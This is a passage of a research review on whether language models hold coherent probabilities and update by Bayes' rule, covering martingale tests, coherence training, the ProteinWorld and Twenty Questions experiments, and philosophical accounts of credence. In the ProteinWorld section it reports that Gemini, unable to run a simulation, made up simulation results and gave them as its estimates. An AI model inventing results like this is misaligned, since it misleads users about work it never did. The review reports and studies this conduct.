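Training on facts alone raised accuracy on new facts from 55% to 83% but didn't make the model more coherent. The anchor reduced the negation error but not the gap between formats, which shrank only when the penalty compared the two answers directly. With all three terms, accuracy was 85%. This supports the view that the incoherence persists because nothing compares contexts. It doesn't show that disagreeing authors caused the incoherence, since the penalty would work whatever the cause.

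The improvement carried over to some new cases. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, became more coherent in the same way. When Dragonevskiy tested it with a Russian phrase for negation that was not used in its training, the median profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the model trained without the penalty. In another experiment, a small network had to choose the bets itself from a mixture of genuine ones and decoys that could never guarantee a profit. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the genuine bets, up from about half.

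Dragonevskiy did all of this work alone, and it has not been peer reviewed. He set his criteria for success before each experiment but did not register them externally. The training sentences came from templates. He has proposed extensions to free text and to models that report a range of probabilities instead of one number, but has not tested them.

### Does coherence training reward confident error?

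A model can be coherent and confidently wrong, and a penalty on incoherence can push it towards certainty. Suppose a change of wording multiplies the odds a model gives a statement by about 1.65. A probability of 0.50 then becomes 0.62, while 0.99 becomes only 0.994. A model can therefore shrink its contradictions by moving its answers towards 0 and 1, without learning anything.

Dragonevskiy's first training experiment, which had no anchor, ran into this problem. Negation errors almost vanished, but in half of the runs the model either gave 0.5 to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. Average accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons was 70%, compared with 95% for models trained without the penalty. Even before any such training, Qwen2.5-7B had very low incoherence on most checks but was nearly certain on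 most items, so some of its apparent coherence was only overconfidence.

Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities never worsens the Brier score, so coherence and accuracy need not conflict. But training can end at any coherent set of probabilities, not just the nearest, and some of these are confidently wrong.

Adding the anchor is a better way to prevent collapse. With it, eight of ten runs of the 1.5B model met the criteria for stability. At 7B, one of four runs still collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Four further runs with a smaller penalty or a stronger anchor did not collapse, but that is too few to show that these changes reliably prevent it. Andrews likewise presents his penalties as an addition to other training signals.

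An anchor needs questions with known answers, and questions about next year don't have them yet. Past forecasting questions that have since been resolved could be used instead. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions and found fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the training did not target consistency. If the reward is a proper score, this approach heavily penalizes confident errors from the start. But Dragonevskiy's fact-trained models became more accurate without becoming more coherent, so rewarding correct answers is not always enough to improve coherence.

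## Do models update on evidence as a Bayesian would?

The coherence tests so far mostly compare probabilities that a model gives on the same information. Bayes' rule describes how probabilities should change when new evidence arrives. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Many researchers call language models Bayesian, but they can mean two different things.

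### A trivial claim and a strong one

Any joint distribution over texts, even one from a transformer with random weights, obeys Bayes' rule for events in those texts, because the rule follows from the definition of conditional probability.

The strong claim is that a model predicts as if it had prior probabilities for some hidden cause of the text, such as the bias of a coin, and updated them as it read. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. A system can predict the next token by extracting from the earlier tokens a summary of everything that bears on the prediction. For coin tosses, the summary is the number of heads and the number of tails, which is also all that a Bayesian needs. A Bayesian who starts out thinking every bias equally likely predicts heads with probability

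(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

After two heads and one tail, this is 3/5, or 0.6.

Most tests of the strong claim study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

### The martingale test

Coin tosses are exchangeable: heads-heads-tails is as probable as tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. De Finetti's representation theorem, on which Zhu and Griffiths based their explanation of incoherent answers, says that any endless exchangeable sequence of tosses has the same probabilities as the tosses of a coin whose bias θ someone first drew at random. For n tosses with h heads,

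P(x₁…xₙ) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) π(θ) dθ

where π is the distribution of the bias. If a model's predictions are exchangeable, the strong claim is therefore true of them, with π as the prior. If they depend on the order of the tosses, the model is not inferring a fixed bias in this way.

Comparing all possible orderings takes too long, so researchers test a consequence of exchangeability, which is that predictions stay the same on average as new draws arrive. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The Bayesian above gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the fourth toss. The prediction for the fifth toss rises to 4/6 if the fourth lands heads and falls to 3/6 if it lands tails, so the average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. To test a language model, researchers let it generate the next draws and check whether its average prediction stays the same.

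A coherent distribution can fail this test. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the first draw being 1. It then assigns a probability of 0.9 to the second draw being 1 if the first was 1, and 0.3 if the first was 0.

| Draws | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.35 |

The probabilities sum to 1, and Bayes' rule holds for every event in the table. But the predicted probability of a 1 rises from 0.5 on the first draw to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 on the second, although the model has received no data except its own output. The order of the draws also matters, since "1, 0" has probability 0.05 and "0, 1" has probability 0.15. Replacing the 0.3 with 0.1 would fix both problems.

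The drift breaks no probability axiom, because 0.5 and 0.6 are probabilities of different events. They have to be equal only if the two draws are interchangeable. Someone who believed a coin was wearing down in a way that favoured heads could assign these probabilities and still be a perfect Bayesian.

Passing the test doesn't prove the strong claim either. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 and moves its prediction a fifth of the way towards each result it sees. The upward and downward moves cancel on average, so the model passes. But it predicts 0.48 after a 1 then a 0, and 0.52 after a 0 then a 1. The model gives more weight to recent draws, which a Bayesian inferring a fixed bias would not do.

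The test also involves a sum over continuations, so for draws further ahead researchers have to estimate the average by sampling.

### Coin tosses and imaginary patients

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduced the martingale test for language models. Its motivating example is a drug company halfway through a trial with 100 patients. The company has a language model generate data for the missing patients, then uses the completed data to decide whether to continue. The patients' order carries no information, so generating more of them should not change the expected result. If it does, the model has in effect invented evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

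Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, on three kinds of artificial data. The first was coin tosses with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the second was numbers from a normal distribution. The third described patients in words. On average, half of them had a symptom, and the probability of a disease was 0.7 for patients with the symptom and 0.3 for the others. Each model read between 20 and about 100 observations and then generated more. The researchers checked whether the generated data drifted further than data that a Bayesian model generated in the same way.

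After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the Bayesian range for the next 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over the next 100 tosses, more models left that range. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed the test involving patients.

A further test measured the models' uncertainty about a coin's bias, which for a Bayesian should roughly halve when the number of tosses quadruples. Uncertainty shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

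Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than those over short ones because, as they note, a model has more chances to go wrong in a long sequence. If it has a 1% chance of losing track at each draw, it will do so at least once in 22% of sequences of 25 draws and in 63% of sequences of 100. More importantly, the experimenters knew that their data were exchangeable because they had generated them, whereas a model has to infer this from the prompt. A Bayesian who allowed for trends would also fail the tests. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that these models did not treat the data as independent draws from a fixed source.

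### Bayesian on average?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* that the martingale test is the wrong standard. Standard transformers receive a position encoding, which tells them where each token is in the text. They need it because word order usually matters, but it also lets order affect predictions when it shouldn't. Chlon and colleagues therefore propose judging a model by its average performance over all orderings of the same data.

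For coin tosses, they prove that this average performance is nearly optimal, as measured by code length, the number of bits needed to record the tosses using the model's predictions. But the proof assumes that the transformer's prediction already stays close to the observed frequency of heads, which is most of what one would want to prove. The theorem is also loose, because it allows the excess code length over n tosses to grow like √(n log n), while a Bayesian's grows only like log n.

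Their experiments used GPT-4o-mini and sequences with equal numbers of zeros and ones. They computed the log probability of the last digit twice, once given all the earlier digits and once with the second-to-last digit left out. The average absolute difference between the two fell from 0.74 for sequences of 10 digits to 0.26 for sequences of 50. *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)* (2025), a commentary on the first version of the paper, objects that this difference does not measure the martingale property.

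The objection is right, because a perfect Bayesian also changes its prediction after each digit. Under the formula for unknown coins, the Bayesian's average difference is about 0.11 with 10 digits and about 0.02 with 50. GPT-4o-mini's differences were about 7 and 13 times as large. Its predictions became steadier with more data, but worse relative to this Bayesian's.

A better experiment shuffled the digits while keeping the number of ones fixed. Shuffling doesn't change a Bayesian's prediction for a coin of unknown bias. After 20 digits, GPT-4o-mini's probability that the next digit was 1 had a standard deviation of 0.10 across orderings, and after 200 it was still 0.05.

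Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses, with four types of position encoding and with none, to find out whether position encodings cause this sensitivity to order. Without position encoding, the order of the digits made no difference, because that network had no way to tell the orders apart. With position encodings, the standard deviation after 20 digits was at most 0.002, about a fiftieth of GPT-4o-mini's. Position encodings therefore make sensitivity to order possible but don't explain how large it is in GPT-4o-mini. The transformers trained only on coin tosses nearly ignored order, so GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity probably comes from training on ordinary text, where order matters.

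The small transformers support the strong claim better than the paper's title suggests. They needed only about 0.002 bits per toss more than a standard Bayesian predictor when averaged over orderings, and at most 0.01 bits more with the worst orderings.

Chlon and colleagues recommend showing a model the same examples in several random orders and averaging its predictions. Averaging over k orders reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √k, as with any average of independent draws. On simple classification tasks, averaging over differently worded prompts could reduce the variation even more. Averaging makes predictions more stable, but it doesn't guarantee that they match what Bayes' rule would give.

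### Answering the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question many times in a row, with all its earlier answers in its context. Because there are only a few options, they could read the exact probabilities for the next answer from the network at every step.

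The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When Kim and colleagues put five independently sampled answers in the prompt, most of this drift disappeared. They also fine-tuned the model to make its predictions for earlier answers match its predictions for later ones, which they estimated by sampling. This reduced the drift further.

The accuracy figures make it hard to accept the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, as Kim and colleagues do. On a test of common sense, Llama answered 78% of questions correctly when asked directly, but only 50% when its answers were taken from the settled probabilities with no sampled answers in the prompt. Adding five sampled answers brought accuracy back to 78%. The settled probabilities may partly reflect a tendency to continue whatever pattern the earlier answers form, and a model with that tendency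 could pass the martingale test, as the model that favours recent draws does.

More stable probabilities were not always better calibrated. On the same test, the calibration error was 0.107 for direct answers, 0.197 with five sampled answers in the prompt, and 0.067 when the model had also been fine-tuned. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

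### Does updating improve with size?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested Bayes' rule on ordinary sentences. In one of their examples, someone's favourite author is either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that this person prefers reading social observers. It is easiest to state the rule in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

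The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a model gives odds of 1 to 2 for Austen against Shakespeare. If the remark about social observers is three times as probable after "My favourite author is Jane Austen" as after the same sentence about Shakespeare, the odds should become 3 to 2.

The researchers computed the old odds, the likelihood ratio and the new odds from separate prompts, using the probabilities the models assigned to words, for 6,460 combinations of two hypotheses, a piece of evidence and a preceding conversation. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the change in log odds and the log likelihood ratio, and it would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

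Although every joint distribution obeys Bayes' rule, a model can score below 1 because the prompts put the sentences in different orders. The likelihoods come from texts in which the author comes first, and the new odds come from texts in which the remark comes first. Bayes' rule would hold exactly if swapping the two sentences never changed a text's probability, so the coefficient measures something close to the exchangeability of sentences.

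The table gives results for the smallest and largest models the paper lists from each family. The slope is the average change in the log odds for each unit of change that Bayes' rule requires, so it should also be 1. The last column is the share of cases in which the odds moved in the right direction.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
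| GPT-2 | 0.14 to 1.61 | 0.477 to 0.595 | 0.351 to 0.329 | 64.4% to 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 to 12.00 | 0.505 to 0.681 | 0.340 to 0.396 | 63.7% to 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 to 10.31 | 0.594 to 0.688 | 0.295 to 0.352 | 70.4% to 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 to 8.03 | 0.658 to 0.739 | 0.381 to 0.457 | 73.8% to 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 to 14.77 | 0.667 to 0.743 | 0.390 to 0.482 | 74.3% to 75.8% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated strongly (0.906) with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But the coefficient is itself a correlation, so it doesn't measure whether the updates are the right size. A model that always moved the log odds a third as far as it should would still score 1.

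The slopes show that every model updated too little. The largest Qwen model had a slope of 0.482, which means that evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 3. Measurement noise also lowers the slope, so the true shortfall may be smaller. Even the largest Qwen model moved the odds in the wrong direction in about a quarter of cases, compared with half for random guessing.

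Imran and colleagues tested only base models, none with more than about 15 billion parameters, and they caution against extending the trend to larger models or to chatbots. They also point out that the probability of a phrase may be a poor measure of how strongly a model believes something.

### Separate chats and a single dialogue

Filbry and colleagues tested more recent models and asked them to state their probabilities. They first checked whether these were coherent, using questions about future events from the benchmark ForecastBench. Ten scenarios paired a statement with its negation, ten paired two wordings of the same question, and ten used a series of six thresholds for a quantity such as the lowest price Nvidia's shares would reach in 2026.

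When each question had its own chat, the answers for almost every combination of model and rule contradicted each other in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90% chance that they would close below $140. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not.

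When all the questions in a scenario were asked in one dialogue, Gemini contradicted itself in only 10% of scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, did so in one of 30. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a reasoning mode, also improved markedly.

The failure rates in separate chats are high partly because the criterion is strict. Any deviation counts, even one percentage point, and a series of six thresholds fails if any of its 15 pairs is in the wrong order. The models also sampled their answers at random, so even a reasonable model would sometimes fail because of noise. The contradiction in the Taiwan example, where the probabilities sum to 123%, is too large to dismiss in this way, but we can't tell from the failure rates how many contradictions are that large.

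### Invented proteins

Because of the coherence results, Filbry and colleagues tested updating within a single context. They built ProteinWorld, a game in which a model must identify a protein from experimental results. A program invents the proteins and their properties, so the model can't have read about them. The prompt contains the prior probabilities and the distribution of every property for every protein, so there is a single correct posterior, the set of probabilities after the update.

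In a small example, four proteins are equally likely, and an experiment measures a property called the helix-torsion index. Each protein has its own normal distribution of values. The measured value, −1.47, has a probability density of 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and almost zero for the other two. The correct probability of Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or about 0.967.

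When Gemma had to answer immediately, it gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It ranked them in the right order and correctly ruled out the other two, but its odds were less than 2 to 1 when they should have been 29 to 1. When it could reason first, it wrote out the densities, applied Bayes' rule and gave Xylocorein the correct probability, 0.967.

The full test used five worlds, each with eight proteins and six possible experiments. After each result, the model updated its probabilities and chose the next experiment. Filbry and colleagues compared the model with a program that updated by Bayes' rule and chose the experiments expected to be most informative.

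Without reasoning, all five models updated badly. By the end, they gave the correct protein a probability that was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than the Bayesian program's. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker models did no better than chance.

Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, and with it their probabilities were almost exactly right after any number of experiments. Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the Bayesian program did. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips or answers cut off mid-calculation. The models also wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct results.

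### Twenty questions

The other game was Twenty Questions, in which the model identifies an animal by asking yes/no questions. No one can specify the correct probability that an arbitrary animal fits an arbitrary question, so the standard is calculated from the model's own probabilities. Suppose the answers so far are that the animal swims and has fur. If the model separately gives these answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.98 for an otter, and 0.99 and 0.70 for a seal, the products are 0.931 and 0.693. If these are the only two candidates and were equally likely at the start, the otter should have a probability of 0.931 / (0.931 + 0.693) = 0.57. Filbry and colleagues compared such values with the model's direct judgement of how well each animal fitted all the answers together.

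Again, all the models did badly without reasoning, and the weakest almost never gave the correct animal much probability. Reasoning helped considerably, and Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

But this comparison changed the readout as well as the reasoning. Without reasoning, the probabilities came from the first token, "Yes" or "No", while with reasoning the models wrote them out as numbers. Since Qwen3.8-27B gave very different probabilities with these two readouts, some of the improvement may come from the change in readout. ProteinWorld is better evidence because the models wrote out their probabilities in both conditions.

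Filbry and colleagues also compared the reasoning models with BED-LLM, a program that uses a language model only to predict the answer to each question for each animal and does all the updating itself. Models told to follow a similar procedure in their reasoning identified the animal about as often as BED-LLM did. This comparison counted correct guesses, so it doesn't show that the models' probabilities were as accurate.

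### When the correct answer has no formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the properties depend on each other in complicated ways, and the experiments measure them with noise. The probability of a result is then an integral over all possible combinations of properties. This integral has no exact formula, but a program can estimate it by sampling, much as one can estimate a sum over continuations.

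Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows its probabilities for four proteins after two experiments, rounded to two decimals. For the row marked "no simulation", they instructed the model in the prompt not to attempt a simulation.

| Condition | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
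| Reasoning | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning, no simulation | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini correctly determined that the integral had no exact solution and that sampling would be a good way to estimate it, but it could not run a simulation, so it made up the results. When told not to simulate, it replaced each distribution with a typical value and ruled out two proteins that together had a probability of 0.42. Later evidence cannot correct such an error, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero.

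When Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. The small remaining differences are consistent with sampling noise, and Gemini matched the Bayesian program's performance over the full test. Gemini was the only model tested with code.

These impressive results concern a different ability from the one Falck and colleagues tested. The prompt in ProteinWorld supplies the prior and everything needed to compute the likelihoods, so the model has to recognise a textbook problem and do the calculation. Questions about a war or an election supply neither, so the model has to estimate both, and if its estimates are poor, its answer will be too, even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

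### Training a model to copy a Bayesian

Another approach is to train a model to update without writing out a calculation. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the user prefers. The user's choices depend on a fixed, hidden weight for each feature. An ideal assistant starts with probabilities for all possible weights, updates them after every choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user.

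Two versions of Gemma 2 9B went through the same fine-tuning, except that one learned to give the ideal assistant's recommendation and the other to give the flight the user actually preferred. The first agreed with the assistant 84% of the time, and the second 69%. The original model agreed about a third of the time, as expected by chance.

The higher agreement is partly expected, since it measures how well a model does what it was trained to do. The mistakes are more informative. When the version trained on the assistant's recommendations was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. The version trained on the user's choices gave them 48% and 26% when it was wrong. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either version's agreement with the assistant, as one would expect of a Bayesian, though individual recommendations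 may still have changed.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes to look for the assistant's probabilities in the networks' activations. In both trained versions, the probes recovered approximate probabilities for the user's weights from the middle layers. The recovered probabilities were closer to the assistant's in the version trained on the assistant's recommendations.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. Inserting a different belief about the user's preferences partly shifted the recommendations of the version trained on the assistant's answers, and no single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. The researchers also fed each version's probed beliefs into the assistant's decision rule. The resulting recommendations were about as good as this version's own, but better than those of the version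 trained on the user's choices, which therefore contained information about the user that it didn't use. Transferring beliefs into that version from the other one made its recommendations more accurate, but still less accurate than the other version's.

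## Can a language model be read as a Bayesian agent?

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that has credences in propositions, keeps them coherent and updates them by Bayes' rule. It also has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that represents how much the agent wants it. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

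Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain, and that it loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 5 by getting wet. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the agent takes it. With a credence of 0.1, the expected loss would be 0.5, and the agent would leave the umbrella at home.

Reading a language model this way also assumes that "the model's credence in rain is 0.3" describes something about the model. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who write such sentences generally mean them literally, as claims that could be true or false. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive.

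### Defining, representing and querying a distribution

A system can define a distribution without having any beliefs about it. Suppose a chess program assigns a probability to every legal move in each position and samples its moves accordingly. If it plays both sides, the probability of a game is the product of its move probabilities, just as the chain rule gives the probability of a text. The program therefore defines a distribution over games, and White's chance of winning is a marginal of that distribution. But a program that picks legal moves uniformly at random also defines such a distribution, and nothing inside it estimates who will win.

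A system represents a probability if one of its internal states carries an estimate of that probability that the rest of the system can use. It can query its distribution if it can work out an event's probability on request, for instance by playing out many games and counting how often White wins.

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, has a network that outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the game's result. These can be inconsistent. Suppose the move probabilities are 0.8 for exchanging queens and 0.2 for attacking, and that if the program keeps playing by its move probabilities, White wins 30% of games after the exchange and 60% after the attack. White's chance of winning is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, but the network's estimate might be 0.5. Its estimates for different positions can also be inconsistent with each other. If they are 0.4 after the exchange and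 0.7 after the attack, their average weighted by the move probabilities is 0.46, not 0.5.

This does not make the distribution over games incoherent, because the estimates are not part of it. The disagreement also need not be a mistake, since AlphaZero learns its estimates from games in which it searches ahead before each move, and so they reflect stronger play than its raw move probabilities would produce.

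A language model's next-token probabilities correspond to the move probabilities, and a sentence it writes, such as "there is a 50% chance of a recession", corresponds to the separate estimate. The next-token probabilities determine how probable it is that a news report written by the model will mention a recession, but the model may not represent that probability, and the number it writes may come from elsewhere.

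The forum post *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* points out that, unlike DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, a language model that learns chess by imitating recorded games gets the same reward whether the moves win or lose. A model that accurately imitates weak players must often predict blunders, even if its network also represents that those moves lose. Its move probabilities are therefore a poor guide to what it "believes" about the position, and an even worse guide to what it "wants".

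### Logical omniscience

No real reasoner can be fully coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version of the probability axioms for sentences in which every logical truth has probability 1. If A entails B, then "B or not A" is a logical truth, so a reasoner who is certain of A must also be certain of B. Someone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem, including theorems nobody has proved yet. This idealisation is called logical omniscience.

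Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, studied such probabilities for a logic rich enough to express ordinary mathematics. They asked what probabilities the remaining sentences should have, given the probabilities of some. They wanted the answer to agree with deductive logic when the given probabilities are 0 or 1, so every valid sentence (one true under every interpretation) must get probability 1. They also wanted observations to be able to confirm general claims such as "all ravens are black".

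Confirming a general claim takes two further conditions. The probability that all ravens are black must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n ravens are black. The claim must also start with a probability above 0, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Hutter and colleagues show that the first condition rules out giving a positive probability to every sentence that could be true, but is compatible with a weaker version of the second. They prove that probabilities with all the properties they want exist.

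Coherent probabilities can exist even if no program can compute them. A coherent reasoner who is certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic gives probability 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every disprovable one. A program that computed these probabilities to within 0.25 could therefore tell provable statements from disprovable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do this for all statements. A language model cannot meet this standard, but neither can a person or any other computer, so the failure isn't specific to language models.

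### What can we ask of a limited reasoner?

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking looks for a more realistic standard. He considers someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. A credence of 1/10 in each possible digit seems sensible, but it violates the theory, which requires certainty in mathematical truths.

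It even permits a kind of Dutch book. A bookmaker who has computed that the digit is 4 can buy a ticket on 4 for 10 cents and collect $1, and the bookmaker wins this bet in every logically possible world. But the bookmaker wins by knowing something the other person doesn't, as with a tip on a horse. To fix this, Hacking requires a probability of 1 only for sentences the person knows to be logical truths.

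Under this standard, limited computation excuses a language model's failure to detect a conflict that appears only after combining a thousand statements. But it is a poor excuse for Qwen3.8-27B's errors on pairs such as "the label is X" and "the label is not X", because recognizing that one denies the other takes almost no computation.

Hacking's proposal does not specify how probabilities should change as someone keeps calculating. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) addresses this by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the reasoner sets the price of every ticket each day. A theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proven sentences.

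A trader is a program that buys and sells tickets each day, taking a number of steps on day n that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. On any day, its holdings have a value in each world that the sentences proven so far don't rule out. The trader exploits the market if, over all days, these possible values never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

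Suppose the prices of a sentence and its negation are 0.6 and 0.5 every day. A trader who sells one ticket of each gains 10 cents a day for certain, and the total grows without limit, so these prices violate the criterion. But if the prices become coherent after a million days, the trader's profit stops at $100,000, which the criterion allows because it is finite.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion, though it is far too slow for practical use. They prove that the prices of any reasoner that meets it converge to coherent probabilities, with 1 for every provable sentence. The reasoner can also learn patterns before it finds the proofs. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if its proof takes much longer to find. For digits of π too remote to compute in time, the price of "this digit is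 7" approaches 0.1 unless some fast program can find a pattern in them. This limit of 0.1 agrees with Hacking's intuition about the bet.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. A reasoner can be badly incoherent for any finite number of days and still meet the criterion, so no finite set of questions could show that a model violates it. A model with fixed weights also has no obvious counterpart to days, although the length of its reasoning might serve as one. So although logical induction is a good account of what an ideal limited reasoner would do, it yields no testable predictions about today's language models.

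### Storing a compact model and computing on demand

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study the theory of agents, describe how a Bayesian agent might work internally. Their agent stores a compact causal model, written like a computer program with small parts that call one another. It doesn't list every possible history of the world with a probability and a utility for each, which would be hopeless for the same reason as listing every continuation of a text. A short program can describe a world much larger than itself, just as a few lines of code can define the factorial of every whole number.

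This agent computes only what it needs. When it sees a bird fly past the window, it doesn't update its beliefs about petrol prices, because the bird is irrelevant to them. When it chooses between two dishes for lunch, it calculates only the difference in expected utility between them, not the expected utility of its whole future, because most of the world is the same under both choices.

To save more work, the agent can store and reuse results. These can become inconsistent with each other, like the 0.5 and the 0.46 in the chess example. The agent can find such conflicts by comparing a stored value with the values it should follow from, but fixing them may take a lot more thought. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they don't have a complete account of how such an agent would update its model.

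On this view, a model's contradictory answers could be stored results that it has not yet reconciled. Training could have worked out many answers in advance, so that the network quickly approximates the answers a Bayesian would give. But this explanation would excuse any contradiction. Calling the system Bayesian adds nothing if all the answers are stored and there is no underlying model to correct them.

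An experiment could distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.6 in separate conversations. An experimenter could ask both questions in one conversation, once with each question first. If the model reconciles its answers by using one underlying estimate, it should give about the same probability of rain both times, perhaps 0.55. If it answers 0.7 for rain and then 0.3 for no rain in one order, and 0.6 for no rain and then 0.4 for rain in the other, it has only subtracted its first answer from 1.

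### Coherence norms for some models

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model has any obligation to be coherent. They distinguish irrational systems, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from arational ones, such as a toaster, to which no norm of rationality applies.

The norms they discuss apply to beliefs, and information alone does not amount to belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about it. Representing the world isn't enough either. Someone who isn't a head chef can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it. By this standard, a text predictor's representation of the world is not a belief, because a false but simpler representation would do its job if it predicted the text better.

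It would be strange to demand coherence from language models, because they learn from authors who contradict each other, while people learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

Hofweber and colleagues think that rewarding a model for true answers, connecting it to the world through a camera, or choosing its training texts for their truth could each turn such representations into beliefs. Once a model aims at truth, incoherence becomes a defect, because some coherent set of credences would have a better Brier score than the incoherent set whatever happened. They concede that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true, which may be too loose a connection to the truth.

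This position is hard to test on a chatbot, which has learned from contradictory texts and then from rewards for truthfulness. It could contradict itself because it fails to be rational or because it copies the texts well. In a companion study, the same group therefore trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a known degree of contradiction. The model's probabilities tracked that degree. Hofweber and colleagues take this largely as a sign that rational norms are having an effect, but a text predictor with no beliefs would produce the same result.

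A more informative test would keep the texts fixed, reward true answers, and check whether the contradictions shrink. Dragonevskiy's experiment is close to this test, and its results suggest that rewarding truth does not by itself make a small model coherent. This result doesn't refute the claim that the norms apply, since people can violate norms that apply to them. Stronger evidence against it would be a finding that the internal states of truth-trained models track the raters' approval whenever approval and truth differ.

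Hofweber and colleagues also hold that norms for updating don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model to update on. When engineers change a model's weights, they alter its beliefs from outside, and the model is not responding to reasons. This argument is convincing for weight changes but less so for text in a prompt. In ProteinWorld, the prompt supplied experimental results, and models with a reasoning mode updated on them almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

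### The case against ideal rationality

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), argues that no amount of scaling will make a next-word predictor coherent. He starts by assuming that the model's token probabilities are semantically coherent, which is often untrue of real models. Semantic coherence means that the token probabilities follow from a single set of probabilities for propositions, so the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" equals the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?"

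Now suppose that A and B cannot both happen, and that the model is unsure which of three hypotheses about their chances is correct.

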